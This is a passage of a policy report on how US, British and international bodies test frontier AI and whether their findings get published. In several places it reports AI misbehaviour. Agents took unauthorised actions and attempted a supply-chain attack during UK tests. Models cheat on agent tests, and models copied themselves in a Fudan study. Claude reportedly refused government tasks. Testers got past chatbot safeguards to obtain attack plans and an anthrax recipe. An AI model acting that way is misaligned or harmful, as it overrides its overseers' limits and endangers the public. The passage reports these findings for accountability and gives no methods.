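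Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many of the 139 flaws were serious. The testers also reportedly found some of the categories in NIST's framework too vague to use, and that finding may have mattered more. NIST wrote the framework for anyone who builds or uses generative AI, so publishing the criticism could have helped many companies that weren't involved in the exercise.

NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website, and hints at the reason by noting that the month was January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Several unnamed people told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee, also unnamed, said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department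 declined to comment.

If those accounts are right, officials under Biden held the report back before anyone in the new administration had objected to it. They would have been acting out of caution, like the scientists who removed controversial words from their grant proposals after a political attack on their field. That doesn't explain why the Trump administration also left the report unpublished. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration called for this kind of testing but also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. One anonymous participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity had kept the report from being published. Another theory is that the government had lost interest in AI risks other than weapons of mass destruction.

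Officials could have justified a short delay to let the four companies fix their products. That justification would have been much weaker by October 2025, when Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise in their paper. They still identified the agency behind the in-person event only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

### How CAISI stopped publishing

The government's specialist testers work in a small centre within NIST that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said innovators would "no longer be limited" by standards he associated with censorship. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre kept the job of leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten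 national security.

CAISI continued to publish after that change. In September 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* drew lessons from a contest in which people devised new attacks on AI agents. CAISI also explained on its research blog how models can cheat on tests of their abilities as agents.

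The centre did this work with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 its director left within days of his appointment. The Associated Press says the government fired him, while Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some unnamed officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. There is no public evidence that he had issued any warning.

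On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre their new models to test before release. Reuters checked the department's website and found that the announcement was gone by 11 May (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Unnamed people later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The deletion left the public unsure whether the government was still testing the companies' models, though it didn't show that the companies had cancelled their agreements.

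The larger restriction came in June. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. CAISI continued to test models internally. The White House didn't confirm or deny the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together".

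Some evidence on the record fits that account. A national-security memo that the White House published in early June names security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. The centre stopped publishing, and the Associated Press reports that Congress started asking why in August. Reports of the instruction and who gave it still rest on anonymous sources. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The company had a commercial interest in dealing with testers it already knew, but it was also asking for scrutiny of its own models.

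The halt should probably have ended by now if it was meant to last only until agencies had implemented the order. The order gave them 60 days to set up its main testing arrangements, and the White House said in early August that the framework was complete. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing. Officials may have decided to make the halt permanent. Or nobody may have had the authority to reverse it, since the director who took over after April resigned within months and the head of NIST was filling in.

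By then the centre had changed its name again. In late September, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 8 November 2026). The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Congress would find an informal arrangement hard to oversee, because there may be no written order specifying who can change or delay a finding. There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has altered a test result.

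### The testing framework that nobody outside may read

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit to see the government's rules, describes two parts of the order of 2 June. One told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". The other told them to agree a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else, and would let "trusted partners" have it early. The order didn't designate this framework as classified.

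Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended access to both worldwide. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) write in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw too narrow to justify withdrawing the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. If the report about Jassy is right, his warning reached an official who could act on it and did, but few employees could get a cabinet secretary's attention that way.

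On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't say what it contained. The unnamed official told Axios, in a remark quoted by Protect Democracy, that the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everybody just because it was unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported that several technology companies went to Washington the next day to review the current draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it.

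CBS News points out that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. People know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman said so. In the invented case, the evaluation engineer couldn't tell whether her company had shown the government the test it left out of its public report. If it had, officials might already be dealing with the danger, but if it hadn't, she might be the only person able to tell them and would have more reason to take the risk.

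Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents but exempts several kinds of secret. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. The group narrowed its request in mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing.

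Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index of 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

- The framework itself, dated 31 July, is seven pages long. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government identified as covering its legal authority. It withheld the draft as internal advice.
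- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with the August remark, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Before classifying information, an authorised official must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. The unnamed official may have been mistaken or imprecise. Officials may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested it, which the rules allow only document by document and with a senior official's direct involvement.

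The claim about internal advice can also be challenged, since courts generally don't let agencies use that claim to withhold a final policy they are applying. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request and argues that the cyber office and the agencies carrying out the framework can't invoke executive privilege. The government has a stronger case for withholding the names of trusted partners, because attackers could target organisations known to have early access to a powerful hacking tool. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

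Oddly, the government's only listed record on legal authority is a draft order written before Trump signed the final one. A voluntary arrangement needs less legal authority than a compulsory one, but a company that watched Anthropic withdraw two models in ninety minutes might not feel free to refuse to take part.

### The government's case for secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy have mostly cited national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. The security argument has some merit, because attackers can use a detailed assessment of a model's hacking ability to learn which model to use and what to ask it. A developer that knows exactly how the government measures danger can also train a model to score well without making it safer.

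Officials can also argue for a single chain of command. If CAISI publishes one verdict on a model while intelligence agencies privately reach another, companies and foreign governments won't know which to believe. A White House office can combine test results with intelligence that civilian scientists never see. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

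That argument holds only if the security agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the order gave the classified testing process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the last of which had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. A single chain of command also makes it easier for one official to stop a finding that embarrasses the government or a favoured company.

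The government can keep dangerous details secret without hiding everything else. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that this view has broad support, with signatories ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress.

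The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since shown how to publish such findings. Its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got around the safeguards on all four in under 12 hours of testing. They then combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to plan attacks with explosives or on the electrical grid, and judged the plans largely viable. The GAO published these findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts and methods, and didn't say which company's product had produced which result.

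Because of that last omission, a school or hospital choosing between the four products can't tell which did worst. The GAO could defend the omission on scientific grounds, though, since it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. CAISI could have published its own assessments in a similar form. The GAO was freer to publish this way because it answers to Congress, so the White House can't order it to stop.

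### What protects a federal scientist who objects

Suppose a scientist at CAISI repeats the evaluation engineer's omitted test on the same model and gets the same alarming score. His supervisor tells him to leave it out of anything the centre sends outside the government. The order may be lawful, because an agency can generally decide which of its findings to publish. Producing the result does not by itself give the scientist the right to publish it.

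A federal scientist has a right to object when a supervisor withholds AI safety findings. In 2012 Congress made clear that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which already covered reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, also covers reports that research has been censored. The law defines censorship as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. The scientist must also reasonably believe that the censorship is causing such a danger, breaking a law, or amounts to an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or gross waste. The scientist would have a good argument if the withheld findings concerned a model that people were already using, and a weaker one if they came from a routine study of how models cheat in tests.

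Classification removes much of this protection:

| Who receives the report | If the finding is unclassified | If the finding is classified |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel | Protected | Protected, if he follows the rules for handling secrets |
| Congress | Protected | Protected only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it, and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
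| The press or the public | Protected unless a statute forbids the disclosure | Unprotected, and possibly a crime |

Even when findings are unclassified, the scientist has less freedom to speak to the press than the entry suggests. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authority, and the centre gets much of its information from developers in confidence. The scientist could probably tell a reporter that his supervisor had shelved an alarming result, but he would risk prosecution if he handed over the developer's test data.

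Officials aren't allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But a scientist who thinks they have done so can't safely act on his own judgement. He can challenge the classification internally or report it to an inspector general. If he gives the document to a newspaper first, he may be prosecuted and have to argue in court that it was improperly classified.

Whistleblower protections for government employees also depend on which agency employs them. The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover NSA staff, who rely on a separate law for intelligence employees that protects reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but not to the press. When the government moves model testing from a civilian centre to the NSA, testers have fewer protected ways to report a concern. The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes confidential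 and policy-making positions, which could include the civilian centre's director.

If the agency punished the scientist, he would complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which can investigate and bring a case before the Merit Systems Protection Board. Both are supposed to be independent of the president, but Trump removed the special counsel and a board member in February 2025. An agency can also take away a scientist's security clearance, which would end his work on classified tests even if he kept his job. The Supreme Court held in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988) that the board can't review the merits of clearance decisions.

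### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also punish a company for what it says. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued for those limits in public. The Pentagon refused any limits on lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

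A supply-chain designation is meant to keep out suppliers whose products someone could use to spy on or sabotage government systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and, as MeriTalk reports, permanently blocked one designation. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation on 25 September.

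| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, on military procurement | Section 4713 of title 41, on federal procurement |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | The designation was invalid under the statute | The Pentagon had enough support for its view that it was |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | No violation |
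| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted | No violation |
| Result | Designation blocked; the Pentagon may still choose another supplier | Designation stays in force |

Lin found the government's evidence "slim". The Daily Journal quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She objected to the government using a security power to punish a company for speaking, but she didn't say the Pentagon had to buy Claude.

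The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April, it refused to pause the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court attributed Hegseth's decision to a refusal by Anthropic, and weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits" on his authority under the statute or the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

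*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought the designation didn't require malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited reported refusals by Claude to do government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

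The two rulings concern different statutes, so they don't formally contradict each other. The military procurement statute refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the Washington case refers to "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. But the rulings reach opposite conclusions about free speech in essentially the same dispute. The loss matters more to Anthropic than the win, since one valid designation is enough to deter government contractors.

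Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that invoking "national security" doesn't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to depend on Claude in combat, but a much weaker reason to forbid an unrelated contractor from using Claude to write invoices.

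Anthropic was arguing openly about how people should use its product rather than revealing a hidden danger, so it wasn't a whistleblower. The appeals ruling could still discourage warnings. Every developer trains its own models and can update them, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer. A company that wanted to say publicly that its model was too unreliable for some military task would have to consider whether the Pentagon might treat the statement as grounds for a designation.

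On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

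In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic’s case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the designation remains in force.

Congress could settle part of the dispute before the courts do. In July, its defence spending bill for next year included a ban on designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The ban would help a company in Anthropic's position that refuses a contract but, as described, would not clearly protect one that accepts the contract and later warns the public about the model.

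## The British testing institute and international scientific panels

A public body needs secure funding, access to models, technical staff, and authority to publish without a minister's or company's consent if it is to warn independently about AI. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, reportedly lost its freedom to publish in June 2026, though it still has access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money and still publishes, but it can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. The International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations scientific panel depend less on any one government, but neither can inspect models.

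### Money, staff and ministers at the AI Security Institute

The British government has backed the institute, which has roughly 100 staff, with £360 million (about $480 million), according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star. The Associated Press estimates that the institute's funding is eight times that of the American centre, which gets $10 million a year. That estimate is probably fairer than dividing $480 million by $10 million, which gives almost fifty, because the British figure appears to cover several years.

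The institute's staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. People who expect to return to the industry have some reason not to offend it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

The institute is part of a government department, and no statute guarantees its existence or budget, so ministers can reorganise it at any time. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

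Ministers can also decide which dangers the institute looks for. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). Kyle said its work wouldn't change. But the institute was founded to study social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks, and it is unlikely to warn of a problem it has stopped studying.

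Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gave the testers an excellent way to reach the prime minister. It also meant that someone who helped shape government policy had a senior role in producing findings that might embarrass the government.

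### What the institute publishes and withholds

In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model, six days after the company announced the model. The government used the findings in *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, which told companies that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model the institute had previously assessed. The warning worked quickly because the testers had early access and the people at risk heard the result within days.

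The AI Security Institute has also reported its own mistakes. Agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions during 122 of its test runs in late July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests. In October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. These reports embarrassed the institute and two companies whose goodwill it needs, so they are fairly strong evidence that it can publish unwelcome findings.

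But much of the institute's research is shared only with selected companies and parts of government, according to The Star. During a New York Times visit, four of the institute's experts got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. It is easy to justify withholding the method and giving the developer time to repair the flaw. The case for withholding the name is less clear. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so naming one product might wrongly suggest that its rivals were safer. But without names, the public can't tell which developers fix their flaws.

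Suppose the institute tested the evaluation engineer's model and got the same alarming score her company had left out of its safety report. It would probably tell the company, which already knew. The institute couldn't demand the company's internal test records, so it might never learn that the published report was incomplete. The public would find out only if the institute chose to publish its own result.

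*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating AI as a security threat moves decisions to a smaller group of people and outside the usual expectations of disclosure and oversight. It cites the change from "safety" to "security" in the names of testing bodies as one sign of this. The British testing institute has published steadily since its name changed, which counts against the strongest version of the argument, though outsiders can't measure how much it withholds.

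Parliament has had some trouble questioning the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained in a letter of 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been just poor administration, since the institute was changing departments at the time.

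On 30 November the government published a letter in which the institute warned Burnham that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control it, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems (UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*). The institute added that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun. Burnham used the warning to argue for an international agreement, a policy he already supported. It would be harder for ministers to publish a finding that an AI system they had just installed across Whitehall was unsafe.

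### The White House request

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have received Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

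Politico reported a likely reason on 24 September. A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official told it that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (the Greek news site Enikos gives a detailed account of the report). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

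Anthropic appears to have complied. In its announcement, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. It declined to comment on Politico's report.

OpenAI's response is less clear. It let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have disregarded the request, or American officials may have already finished with Astra. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and hasn't publicly confirmed whether the institute tested them first.

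The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to Byrne about Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" and that the institute spoke to its industry partners, including Anthropic, every day. He also mentioned the Astra test. The passages quoted in the press don't explain why Anthropic excluded foreign organisations. De Zoete may not have known, since Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

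The US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers as well as testers. The cyber director's office had also asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House therefore seems to have wanted control over early access in general, and there is no public evidence that it feared what the British testers would find.

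The American centre had stopped publishing its assessments, and Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States, so no government testing body was known to have the model and be free to tell the public about it. The institute couldn't wait for a public release either, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).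 Neither government appears to have published any terms.

### Whether a British law would secure access

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It found ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak protection for whistleblowers and a lack of legal powers to obtain models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training and stop releases.

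One argument for the voluntary system is that companies may share more with a research partner than with an inspector who can punish them. Keeping the two bodies separate would partly address this. But a British law would be of limited use if the US government objected. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country. If the US government forbade an American company to provide that access, the company would have to leave the British market or defy its own government, and the institute might get nothing either way.

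### The two international panels

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 100 contributors to the 2026 edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, serving three years in a personal capacity |
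| How governments take part | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The secretary-general proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses |
| Output | A main report, with shorter updates between editions | An annual summary report that doesn't prescribe policy |
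| Evidence | Mostly published research and company documents | Existing research |

Governments' nominees could suggest changes to the International AI Safety Report, but its writers had full discretion over its content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, so each government can try to weaken sentences it dislikes.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final text, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to Time magazine. Its publication without US backing is good evidence that even the government with the most influence over AI companies couldn't stop it, though it isn't clear whether Washington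 objected to the findings or simply wanted less to do with international projects.

The report is less independent in its finances and administration. The AI Security Institute coordinated the first version in May 2024, and the British government has supported the work since. In January 2025 the minister responsible sent the final text to a committee chair in Parliament before publication (Kyle (2025)). This early access does not show that the government controlled the report, but if the government lost interest, the next edition could be much harder to produce.

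The international report's greater limitation is that it depends on developers to disclose what their tests found. The 2026 edition reported that several developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out their models helping novices to make biological weapons. It could include this because the developers had disclosed it themselves. If a company left a test out of its own safety report, as the engineer's company did, the test would be missing from the international report as well.

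The UN panel has the same problem. More than 2,600 people applied to join, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved the secretary-general's 40 choices by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules make it hard for one country or company to dominate the panel, but they don't give it any information.

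The panel's first report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses existing research. It can ask for evidence but can't compel a company to hand over a model or a test record. Companies sometimes volunteer evidence to the UN. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council about the risks of increasingly powerful AI (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). Because companies choose what to tell the UN, they can discuss the risks of AI in general without disclosing their own bad results.

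An insider could fill that gap, but California's frontier AI law doesn't protect reports to UN bodies or the EU's AI Office.

The British institute coordinates a network of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). These members could also give both panels test results that don't come from the developers. But the September request showed that the US government can interrupt all the foreign members' access to American models at once.

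### What is documented about China

Chinese researchers can publish some alarming findings about Chinese models. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba succeeded in 90 per cent of trials and one from Meta in 50 per cent. The researchers called for international cooperation to control the danger. Nobody appears to have stopped or punished them.

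The clearest written restrictions concern software flaws. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. The ban on early publication resembles coordinated disclosure, but the early report to the state is more worrying because it could give Chinese intelligence agencies time to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. The rules probably cover a security flaw in an AI company's software, but it is less clear that they cover a model giving dangerous answers.

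The ministry has acted against a company that told others about a software flaw first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed the usual advice of security researchers and privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported the following month that the ministry had suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because it hadn't told the ministry promptly.

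Evidence from outside computing also suggests that the Chinese government can restrict research on a sensitive subject. In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted notices, later removed, saying that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed approval from central government officials. No comparable order on AI safety research seems to have become public.

There is also no well-documented case of a Chinese developer punishing an employee for warning that a model was dangerous. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since censorship would make such a case hard to report. Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of reports by testing the models themselves. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so foreign testers don't need the company's permission to examine them or publish the results.
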